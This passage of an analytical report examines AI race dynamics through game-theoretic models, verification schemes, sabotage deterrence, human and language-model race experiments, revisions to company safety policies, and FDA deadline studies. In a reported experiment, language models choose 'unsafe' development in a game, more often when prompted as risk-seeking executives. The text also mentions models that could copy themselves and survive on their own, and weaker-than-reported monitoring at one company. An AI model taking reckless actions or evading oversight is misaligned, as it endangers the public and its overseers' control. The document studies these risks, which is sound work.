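The intermediate region is much like a stag hunt. Each company can keep the other from speeding up by threatening to race forever if it does, and the threat is believable because racing is also an equilibrium there. High danger makes cooperation easier, contrary to Tan's result that a shared catastrophe cancels out. The rivals in Tan's model have already started their final sprint, while these companies can still prevent one.

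In the pacing strategy, a company that is behind races to catch up while the leader waits, perhaps after going a little further. Once they are level, they advance together at the pace safety allows. The leader therefore gives up its lead, which a real market leader would probably resist. The leader in the model also prefers to keep racing if its lead is valuable enough.

An agreement can also come too late. If capabilities have already passed the safety threshold, the companies must pause until safety catches up, and their existing models remain dangerous in the meantime. With a constant hazard of 3 per cent in the example, pausing is better for both companies than racing on only if safety can catch up within about 2.6 years. This is a good reason to agree on limits before they are needed.

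### Gan's estimate of the gap

Gan estimates how much faster companies develop AI when they compete than they would under a common rule. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company puts a fixed share of its computing power into capability research. In the model, three competing companies each devote half of their computing power to this research and finish the period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the risk to about 6 per cent.

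The gap comes from what each company counts when it considers delaying another month. A company that waits alone loses 0.0025 of its expected payoff because later money is worth less, and another 0.025 because its chance of winning the commercial prize falls. But it bears only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, so it will wait only if the month removes three times its total loss of 0.0275, or about 0.083 of cumulative hazard. Under a common rule, every company arrives a month later, so the odds of winning stay the same, and the companies count all of the hazard. The delay is then worthwhile if it removes just 0.0025 of cumulative hazard.

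| Arrangement | Computing power used for research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The last row describes a near halt in research. Companies still finish because the model assumes that their computing power doubles every six months. By the end, 0.06 per cent of it would be more than all the computing power they had at the start. It's hard to believe that companies would keep buying chips at that rate for almost six years while using so few of them for research. A rule that delays them by a year is easier to imagine, and it leaves the risk at 47 per cent.

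One company's restraint reduces the risk much less than a rule that binds all three. If one company cuts its research to 0.06 per cent, its rivals slow only from 50 to 35 per cent and the risk falls to 57 per cent. This reduction is about 27 per cent of what the common rule would achieve.

In the rows with different numbers of companies, the assumption is that an extra company doesn't make the industry more dangerous at a given speed. If each company instead adds its own danger, companies may slow down as more of them join, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five companies.

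Immediate publication of all capability research would slow companies to the same pace as the common rule. It would end the contest and make each company take into account all the danger it adds. Every discovery would advance everyone, so a company that did less research would slow the whole industry. Full publication is a useful ideal to compare with real policies, but Gan takes catastrophe to mean misaligned AI, and the model leaves out criminals and terrorists who might use the published research.

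Gan concludes that the White House Accord would not slow the race, but this follows almost directly from the assumptions, because the accord leaves each company free to choose how much research to do. The result on the accord's audits, which might lead companies to do more safety work, is more informative. If every company had to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the risk would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. But companies would respond by raising the share used for capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, which is all they would have left. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the risk would be about 4 per cent.

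### What the numbers depend on

These figures describe a scenario rather than the real industry. The 18 months and the 75 per cent risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing companies use half of their computing power for research, then sets the value of a head start so that they choose to. The model therefore shows how strong competition must be if companies race this fast, but it can't show that competition makes them do so.

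Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 per cent risk at full speed:

| | Risk of 75% at full speed | Risk of 25% at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Research share under a common rule | 0.06% | 0.72% |
| Hazard a month must remove before a racing company accepts it | 0.083 | 0.017 |
| The same, as a multiple of the common rule's figure | 33 | 6.9 |
| Research share if the contest disappeared | 0.33% | 5.2% |
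| Research share if each company counted all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 3.1% |

A common rule now lowers the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. In the more dangerous scenario, ending the contest by sharing out the prize slows companies more than charging them for all the danger they add, but in the less dangerous scenario it slows them less. A government would need a good estimate of the danger before choosing between the two.

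If the full-speed risk is below about 12 per cent, the model can explain a fast race without a contest, because discounting and the uncounted hazard would already push companies past the assumed speed. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 per cent, though the model's figure should be higher because it assumes a rapid takeoff.

The companies in Gan's model also can't respond when a rival changes speed, because each chooses its research share only once. Those in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond, which is why they hold back when the danger is great, while Gan's companies race despite a 75 per cent risk. Gan accepts that companies might behave differently if they could observe one another's leads. The figures of 18 and 69 months therefore indicate what is at stake if companies can't coordinate, but they aren't evidence that companies will fail to coordinate.

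### When information helps

A company's threat to punish a rival for speeding up works only if the company notices in time. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between building a model and releasing it, during which rivals can't see the model.

Pacing can survive more secrecy when the danger is greater. In the earlier example, with a constant hazard of 3 per cent a year, pacing survives if models stay hidden for less than about 4.8 years. If the hazard is 2.1 per cent, just above the boundary, pacing fails once models stay hidden for more than about five months. Above 5 per cent, it survives however long they stay hidden. An embedded evaluator, the first step in Amodei's plan, would help by reporting progress before release.

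The companies must also trust each other. In January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if everyone else paused too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two companies in this position, each of which can stop but never restart. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because the first to stop knows its rival will follow. If each learns of the other's stop after a long enough delay, both may race until disaster strikes.

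If each company suspects that its rival might never stop, whatever happens, the outcome depends on how much they trust each other. They race to disaster if trust is low, but two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever if it is high. With trust in between, better monitoring can at first make matters worse, because a company that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait and stop second, and neither stops if both wait. Monitoring helps once it is fast enough that the first company to stop loses little. Slow or partial inspection may therefore do less good than its designers expect.

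Armstrong and colleagues had found a different danger, that a leader who learns that a rival is close behind will cut its safeguards. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, explain when this danger outweighs the benefits of openness. Two states trade safety for performance much as Armstrong's teams do, but the better performer no longer wins for certain:

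chance of winning = e^(*m* × own performance) ÷ (e^(*m* × own performance) + e^(*m* × rival's performance))

The number *m* measures the decisiveness of the race. If a state outperforms its rival by 0.2, its chance of winning is 55 per cent when *m* is 1, 77 per cent when *m* is 6 and 98 per cent when *m* is 20. In Armstrong's model, *m* is infinite, so even the smallest advantage guarantees a win.

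Learning a rival's capability can make a race safer or more dangerous. States that find they are far apart compete less, while states that find they are close cut safeguards to get ahead. When a race is very decisive, a tiny sacrifice of safety can win it, so the harm from discovering a close rival can outweigh the benefit of discovering a distant one. When luck matters more, sacrificing safety gains little even against a close rival, and openness is safer than secrecy. In an example with high enmity, the safer option changes at an *m* of about 6.

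This largely reconciles the two results. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a small lead brings a small gain in profit, so the model resembles a race that isn't very decisive. Like Armstrong's teams, the states in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model cannot punish a rival. Openness about AI is therefore most dangerous near the end of a race that one side expects to win outright, and most useful before that.

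Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the pattern with four historical cases:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities secret** | South Africa's nuclear programme: little racing | Missile race of the 1950s: intense racing |
| **Capabilities public** | Space race after Sputnik: intense racing | Non-Proliferation Treaty: little racing |

In the missile race, the Soviet Union exaggerated its strength, so the United States believed it was behind and built missiles quickly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only four missiles to its own 40. Better information might have prevented much of that build-up. But four chosen cases can't test the theory, because they differ in many other ways. For example, states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty also received technology in return for their restraint and risked retaliation if they broke the treaty.

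What an inspector reveals also matters. The inspector could report whether each company is keeping to an agreed speed without publishing how far apart the companies are. That would let rivals respond to cheating while giving them less reason to panic about a narrow lead.

### Agreements between states

The same reasoning applies to the United States and China, although no government above them can enforce a common rule. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race? (2026)* models two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause. It emphasises the gap between them because the leader can pause from a position of strength, while the laggard is tempted to cut corners to catch up.

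The leader could reward the laggard for holding back. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because each side would lose something by leaving. For AI, the leader might share medical models or safety methods, as long as these didn't help the laggard build what it had promised not to.

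Most agreements would need verification, since a state that slows down could fall behind a rival that secretly keeps going. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development (2025)* assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars on a forbidden project and billions more on hiding it. Checks designed for companies would be much too weak against such a state.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI (2025)* therefore proposes six layers of verification, so that some can catch what others miss. The work includes searching for secret backdoors in chips, protecting whistleblowers from their own governments, and "compute accounting", which checks whether a country's declared calculations account for how its chips have been used. An inspector might repeat a sample of those calculations. But an AI model can give slightly different answers to the same question on different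 runs, so the inspector must distinguish innocent differences from false declarations.

Suppose each of the six layers has a 40 per cent chance of catching a secret project. If they work independently, the chance that at least one catches it is about 95 per cent. But if the state hides the project in a data centre that three of the layers never examine, the chance falls to 78 per cent. The number of layers therefore matters less than whether one trick can defeat several at once.

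### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think that rivals may restrain one another even without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they propose "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, modelled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival making a bid for sole control of superintelligence would sabotage the project before it succeeded, whereas nuclear retaliation comes after an attack. Expecting sabotage, neither state would make such a bid.

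The sabotage could begin with cyberattacks on training runs and escalate to covert damage to power lines and, in the extreme, missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make this less dangerous by communicating, helping verify each other's activities and building data centres away from cities.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction (2025)* suggests that something like this may be the default. It cites Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These cases show that states will attack a rival's dangerous technology, but they are weaker evidence about attacks between great powers, because none of the targets had an arsenal like America's or China's. The sabotage also didn't stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

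Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three parts and estimates the probability of each. For it to hold, China must expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless (70 per cent), China must then carry out attacks that delay American development by at least six months (60 per cent), and the United States must back down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent). Multiplied together, these give about 25 per cent. They are one person's estimates, but they show how an argument can be more likely wrong than right even when each step is likely.

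The most serious objection is that states can't see well enough what their rivals are doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that chips and data centres are poor measures of progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that relied heavily on better algorithms. Progress may also come in sudden jumps or in many laboratories at once, and spies sent to watch a project could steal its methods and speed up the race. Rendall and colleagues add that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that a state might enter a crisis without knowing that a rival had already broken into its computers, in which case both sides could expect to win.

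Poor information is especially dangerous when the stakes are high. Suppose attacking a rival would do a state 30 units of harm, while letting the rival reach superintelligence first would do it 100. The state should attack if it thinks there is more than a 30 per cent chance that the rival is about to succeed. If losing the race would do 300 units of harm, it should attack at anything above 10 per cent. At that level of suspicion, nine out of ten attacks would hit projects that were not about to succeed. A state that expects such an attack has a reason to strike first.

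There is also no obvious point at which a project becomes dangerous enough to attack. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that the red lines are unclear and hard to monitor, and doubts that sabotage would stop progress. A country could enlarge its training runs a little at a time and never give its rival a clear reason to act. Delaney answers part of this objection well by arguing that vague threats can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its jets, but the possibility makes it more careful. A state could also use small attacks to show where its limits are before resorting to larger ones.

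Supporters of MAIM answer that the danger exists whether or not anyone endorses the doctrine. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that states have a strong incentive to threaten sabotage because a rival with superintelligence might build weapons that overcome even nuclear deterrence. This is a persuasive reason to prepare for such threats, but whether governments should make them more effective depends on how likely the threats are to start a war.

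A leading state might avoid an attack by convincing its rival that it would not abuse its advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint (2026)* models this as the reverse of ordinary deterrence, in which a state tries to show that it is willing to fight. But a promise made before a state becomes dominant may not bind it afterwards. Delaney suggests that the United States could instruct its AI systems not to help overthrow foreign governments, but doubts that it would agree to constrain itself.

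A country that slows down needs good computer security to stop a rival from catching up by stealing its models, but deterrence by sabotage works only if the rival can breach that security. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects become resistant to cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles will remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Delaney therefore lists forgoing the highest level of security among the policies that a supporter of MAIM might favour. Weaker security would also make it easier for criminals and hostile states to steal the models.

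Verification offers a way out of this dilemma, because inspectors whom both sides accept can provide information that states would otherwise need spies to get. Delaney thinks a standoff based on sabotage could last for years only if each side could confirm that the other was complying. States might then threaten sabotage mainly as a penalty for breaking an agreement, and they would have less need to guess when to use it.

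## How people and companies behave under race pressure

The models of racing and restraint assume that players respond sensibly to their payoffs and to one another. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested this assumption on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, and 340 finished. The average age was 28.5, and 44 per cent were South African.

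Each participant represented a company in a race for "technological supremacy" against one other participant. In every round, both chose between safe and unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. A safe choice moved a company one step forward, and an unsafe choice moved it one and a half. Each choice also earned points, worth two pence apiece:

| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
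|---|---|---|
| **Play safe** | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| **Play unsafe** | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and after each later one. The company that had gone furthest won 100 points (£2), and tied companies shared the prize. Only a winner, or a company that tied, could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything it had earned in the race:

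chance of a setback = maximum risk × share of rounds played unsafe

Separate groups played with maximum risks of 10, 60 and 90 per cent. If the maximum was 60 per cent and the winner had played unsafe in six of ten rounds, the risk was 36 per cent.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices after round one | Each expects if both always play safe | Each expects if both always play unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
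| 10% | 64.0% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 55.8% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 56.4% | 59 | 7 |

Contrary to Domingos and Han's prediction, people played safe about as often at 90 per cent as at 60, and the groups differed by only 0.03 standard deviations. People who had chosen riskier gambles in an earlier task also did not play unsafe more often.

People played unsafe more often when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, by about a third of a standard deviation. But the researchers added that group after seeing how the others had behaved, and 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the group with a maximum risk of 60 per cent. In regressions that control for nationality, age and sex, the difference is no longer statistically significant.

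These results fit the theory poorly. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives the predictions of Domingos and Han's evolutionary model at its main setting: 99 per cent unsafe play when the maximum risk is 10 per cent, 98 per cent when it is 60 per cent, and 2 per cent when it is 90 per cent. To get closer to what people did, Domingos and Han had to make the model's players much less sensitive to money. In the fitted version, when a player compares its strategy with one that earns 50 points more, it switches only 62 per cent of the time.

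### Does falling behind make people reckless?

Domingos and Han found no support for their predictions, so they looked for other patterns in the 2,888 choices that 338 people made after the first round. The clearest was that people tended to play unsafe after their rival had. For a player who had just played safe, a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by 1.8, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to 65 per cent.

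The effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each step that a player was behind multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by 1.34, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to 57 per cent. A one-step gap takes two rounds to open if one player plays unsafe and the other safe. The effect is barely significant (p = 0.048) in one version of the analysis and not significant (p = 0.11) in another that leaves out each player's first move.

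The effect of position also depends on the player's own last move. Among people who had just played unsafe, the estimates are in the opposite direction, with those *ahead* slightly more likely to play unsafe again. Unsafe play puts a company in front, so habitually reckless players tend to lead, which makes the effect of position hard to isolate. Domingos and Han had planned in advance to use a type of regression that allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout. In that type of regression, neither the rival's last move nor falling behind quite reaches statistical significance after two safe moves.

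The experiment therefore moderately supports the idea that recklessness spreads between rivals, but only weakly supports the idea that laggards are more reckless than leaders. It can't show how much competition adds to risk-taking, because every participant had a rival. Measuring that would require a comparison group who developed the technology alone.

The rules also made losing unusually safe. If the maximum risk is 90 per cent and a rival always plays unsafe, a player who plays safe once and unsafe from then on finishes half a step behind, can't suffer a setback and expects about 17 points. A player who plays unsafe from the start expects only 7. The game also had no outsiders who could be hurt, whereas a real winner's catastrophe could harm the company that came second and everybody else.

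### Language models in the same race

In August 2026 Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the game, each against a copy of itself in 30 races. They compared the models' first five rounds with those of the human players.

| Player | Unsafe choices in rounds one to five |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
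| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but people varied far more than most of the models. When the researchers sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play, people showed all eleven. GPT-5-nano stuck to three mostly safe patterns in 95 per cent of cases, and Claude Opus 5 showed only two.

The models also reacted to different things. Claude Opus 5 almost always played unsafe when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent, so it responded to risk much more sharply than people did. GPT-5-nano hardly reacted to the risk. For people and Claude Sonnet 5, the best predictor of the next choice was the rival's last move. For GPT-5-nano, it was how far ahead or behind it was.

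In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 20 per cent of the time when leading and 33 per cent when last, as the falling-behind theory predicts. But when Pham and colleagues told it to act as a risk-seeking executive, it played unsafe more often when leading (63 per cent) than when last (50 per cent). The researchers suspect the same problem as in the human data, that unsafe play had put the leaders in front.

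Changing the instructions to describe the executive as most risk-seeking rather than most cautious raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's own attitudes to risk, measured before the race, were almost unrelated to how they played. A company that delegates development decisions to AI agents may therefore get whatever level of caution its instructions suggest, although a game is weak evidence for that.

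It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues ran their full comprehension test on a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but reconstructed the current state of the race only 37 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent of the time. Changing the story used to present the same game raised its unsafe play from zero to as much as a third. These results are a poor guide to how people would behave, and mainly show that researchers can't simply substitute language models for human players.

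### What companies promised

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four large developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. The following April, Politico reported that three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and others joined later. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the first signatories, along with companies from Europe, the Middle East and Asia. The signatories promised to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their models and, as Total Telecom reported, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not mitigate its risks. That promise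 did not depend on what rivals did, though each company could decide how much risk was too much.

Many companies did the easier part of what they agreed to, which was to publish a safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have done so. They also promised to stop, which is harder, and the two best-known frameworks have since changed what the company will do if a rival does not stop.

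OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities in one of these areas without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm "rigorously" that this has happened, then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

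The clause makes some sense, because if criminals can already get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI's refusals will stop few of them. The conditions also prevent two companies from repeatedly undercutting each other, because each would have to stay above the other. But the least careful company's safeguards set the minimum for the others. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 per cent of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 40 per cent. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stopped only 41 per cent, if it judged that the overall risk would hardly change. The clause doesn't require it to restore the old safeguards if the rival later improves. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this part of the framework.

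Anthropic's change went further. Its original policy of September 2023, quoted in PC Gamer, required the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February, dropped that commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says the company can't promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations by itself.

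The new policy limits the situations in which Anthropic promises to delay, but it has no clause like OpenAI's that permits weaker safeguards when a rival has them. The promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

| Situation | Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic, 2026 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
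| The company has a clear lead | Pause until safeguards are ready | Delay until the risk is contained or the lead is gone | Keep required safeguards |
| Close race, all rivals careful | Pause until safeguards are ready | Delay until at least as safe as rivals | Keep required safeguards |
| Close race, one rival careless | Pause until safeguards are ready | No promise to delay | May weaken safeguards, but must stay above the rival |

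The last row is the dangerous case in the race models. Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals is a sensible strategy for a stag hunt, since it assures them that they won't lose the race by showing restraint. But the promise requires strong evidence that *every* relevant competitor is careful. If each of five competitors has an independent 80 per cent chance of meeting that standard, the chance that all five do is only 33 per cent.

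Anthropic narrowed the gap a little in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, where it says it would "strongly consider pausing" even in cases that its promises don't cover. If it justifies going ahead mainly by pointing to the risks that other companies already create, the decision needs approval from both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board.

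### Restraint under pressure

Some companies have also shown restraint. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Those companies could have said the tests were inconclusive and released the models unchanged.

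Some companies have held models back. In 2019 OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages over nine months because it feared misuse. In July 2025 it postponed a model that anyone would be able to download, saying it needed more safety tests, and released it a few weeks later. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so they could fix weaknesses in their software before attackers found them. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 is another example, if it was as costly as Altman and Brockman wrote.

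These cases rule out the simplest version of the race theory, in which no company ever gives up time or sales for safety. They are weaker evidence that companies would accept a large loss, because GPT-2 had few competitors, the 2025 delay was short, and a restricted release can still earn money and attention.

Safety can also help sell a product. Anthropic writes in its February policy that it broadly expects to lead the industry in practices that reduce risk, and it has built much of its reputation on that claim. A company that sells itself on safety has a reason to be visibly careful even in a race, but much less reason to be careful where customers can't see, such as when it tests unreleased models.

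### Was it the race?

Anthropic told Business Insider that its February change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. In the policy, Anthropic describes a collective action problem in which, if one company paused and others didn't, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

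This is better evidence than an outsider's guess about motives. But a company is more comfortable blaming rivals than admitting that it might not meet its own standard. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". Participants in the experiment reacted after a rival had made an unsafe move, whereas Anthropic loosened its promise because it expected a rival to make one. If every company does the same, promises can weaken across the industry before anyone has behaved recklessly.

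Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no company's safety promises were worth anything. A kinder reading is that Anthropic replaced a promise it might have broken with one it would keep. Rivals deciding whether to show restraint need to predict what other companies will do, so an honest weak promise can be more useful to them than a strong one nobody believes. The new promise still gives the public less protection than Anthropic had led people to expect.

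Other revisions appear to have little to do with rivals. When OpenAI rewrote its framework in 2025, it removed persuasion from the list of severe risks and said it would handle persuasion through other policies. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between full evaluations from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had made teams put frequency ahead of quality. It also decided that models with an early ability to copy themselves and survive on their own would not need the stronger safeguards it had planned. These revisions reflect changed judgements about the risks or how to test for them, and those judgements may have been right.

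The explanations are often hard to separate. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer required protecting models against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic said that the threats in question didn't call for such protection. The timing suggests that the launch date also mattered, though Anthropic may still have believed its argument about risk.

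The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews before the 2025 revision, and the *New York Times* later reported that its executives had dismissed internal warnings. Race pressure would explain both, but so could bad management, since organisations without a close competitor also ignore warnings. In 1986, for example, managers at NASA and one of its contractors went ahead with the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* over engineers' objections, and it broke apart 73 seconds into its flight.

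Each explanation calls for a different remedy. If competition is the cause, a common rule would help every company keep the promises it wanted to keep. If managers ignore bad news, they may still do so under a common rule, and independent reporting to the board or a regulator would help more. If a company has honestly lowered its estimate of a risk, someone needs to check the estimate.

### Behind the published documents

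Anthropic's 2026 policy includes a check of this kind. Every three to six months, the company publishes a redacted report on the risks of its models. If a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that outsiders couldn't judge the risk, Anthropic must give at least one outside reviewer a nearly complete version and ask for a public assessment. The reviewer can have no financial interest in Anthropic and should say whether the missing material matters to any disagreement with the company.

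METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So at least one company's published account made its safeguards look better than they were, even though it is among the more open companies and had let METR see the missing material. The finding doesn't show why the monitoring was weak. The race may have left engineers too little time, or they may not have known how to do better.

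Published documents are also a biased record. Companies have good reason to announce a delay that makes them look responsible and little reason to announce that they cut a test short, so a search of public statements will make restraint look more common than it is. News reports have the opposite bias because a broken promise makes a better story than a kept one. Counting published examples of restraint and of broken promises therefore can't show how often race pressure changes a decision.

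Laboratory experiments avoid that bias because they record every choice, but they leave out most features of a real company. A participant playing for £2 has no investors, lawyers or safety staff, and can't spend a month talking to the other side before deciding. Executives also differ from a random sample of the public, since people who think a race is too dangerous may not run a company in it.

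Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies. An embedded evaluator could record how long each round of testing was supposed to take, how long it actually took and when managers learned of a rival's plans. If a company repeatedly cut its tests from 30 days to 10 in the week after a competitor's launch, even though its own estimate of the danger hadn't changed, that would be much stronger evidence of race pressure than anything written in a safety framework.

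## What faster and slower rule-making has cost

Regulators also work under time pressure, and decades of American drug approval records show how that affects their decisions. A regulator can err by approving a product that turns out to be harmful, or by refusing or delaying a good one that people need. Haste makes the first error more likely, and caution makes the second more likely.

In a typical drug trial, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts a 2.5 per cent chance that a drug with no benefit will pass by luck. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, looked for the threshold that would do the least overall harm from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones, given the severity of each disease. The best threshold was 27.9 per cent for pancreatic cancer, which they treat as a terminal illness with no existing therapy,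 and 1.2 per cent for prostate cancer. By this measure, the usual standard is much too strict for pancreatic cancer drugs and about twice as lax as it should be for prostate cancer drugs, so people who call the FDA too slow and people who call it too hasty can both be right about different drugs.

### Approvals just before a deadline

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees for reviewing their products. In return, the agency agreed to decide on nine out of ten applications by a deadline. The deadline is six months for urgently needed drugs; for others it was 12 months at first, then ten. If the agency missed too many deadlines, it could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees.

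In a 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA had approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it had approved at any other time. They counted how many in each group later left the market for safety reasons or acquired a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label.

The FDA disputed the data. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings but said many were also missing from the agency's own records. The first row of figures below comes from KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, and the second from KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

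| | Severe problems, approved near deadline | Severe problems, approved at other times | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2008 | 14% of 97 drugs | 3% of 216 drugs | About 5 |
| Corrected, July 2008 | 15% of 88 drugs | 5% of 226 drugs | About 3.4 |

An odds ratio compares the odds of a problem in the two groups, where the odds are the number of drugs with a problem divided by the number without one. The correction reduced the ratio by a third because only seven drugs in the original comparison group had problems, so a few missing warnings made a large difference.

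A later, larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), first showed that the deadlines changed the timing of FDA decisions. For an urgently needed drug still under review, the monthly rate of approval was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, then fell almost twelvefold by the eighth. Before 1992, there was no such surge in the sixth month.

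They then examined 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. Approval near the deadline multiplied the odds of a later black-box warning by 3.27 and of a safety withdrawal by 6.92. For a drug with a 5 per cent chance of a black-box warning, that would raise the chance to about 15 per cent. Records of the FDA's advisory committees suggest that deadlines cut short the last stage of a review, when officials settle the label and plan how to manage known risks.

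In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli re-examined the question with what they considered a clean data set and added explanations that the 2012 study had left out. They found no robust or statistically significant link. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, also wrote the agency's 2008 reply, so neither side was disinterested.

One possible explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review. A drug with ambiguous trial results could be more likely to reach the deadline and more dangerous, even if reviewers didn't hurry. The comparison group partly guards against this, since it includes drugs approved after the deadline as well as long before it. But Carpenter himself said nobody could show that two more months would have made the difference for any particular drug.

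Research on a different kind of deadline provides some support. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that about 20 per cent of drug approvals come in a rush before the December holidays, more than twice the share an even spread over the year would produce. These drugs are associated with more adverse outcomes. The researchers attribute the pattern to "desk-clearing" by officials who want to finish their work before the break. Together, the studies give moderate evidence that hurrying the end of a review is dangerous, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

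The faster system was not necessarily worse overall. The fees also paid for more reviewers, and patients got useful drugs sooner. The US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) summarised an estimate by Tomas Philipson and colleagues in *The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2006). They calculated that faster access saved between 180,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons caused the loss of at most 56,000.

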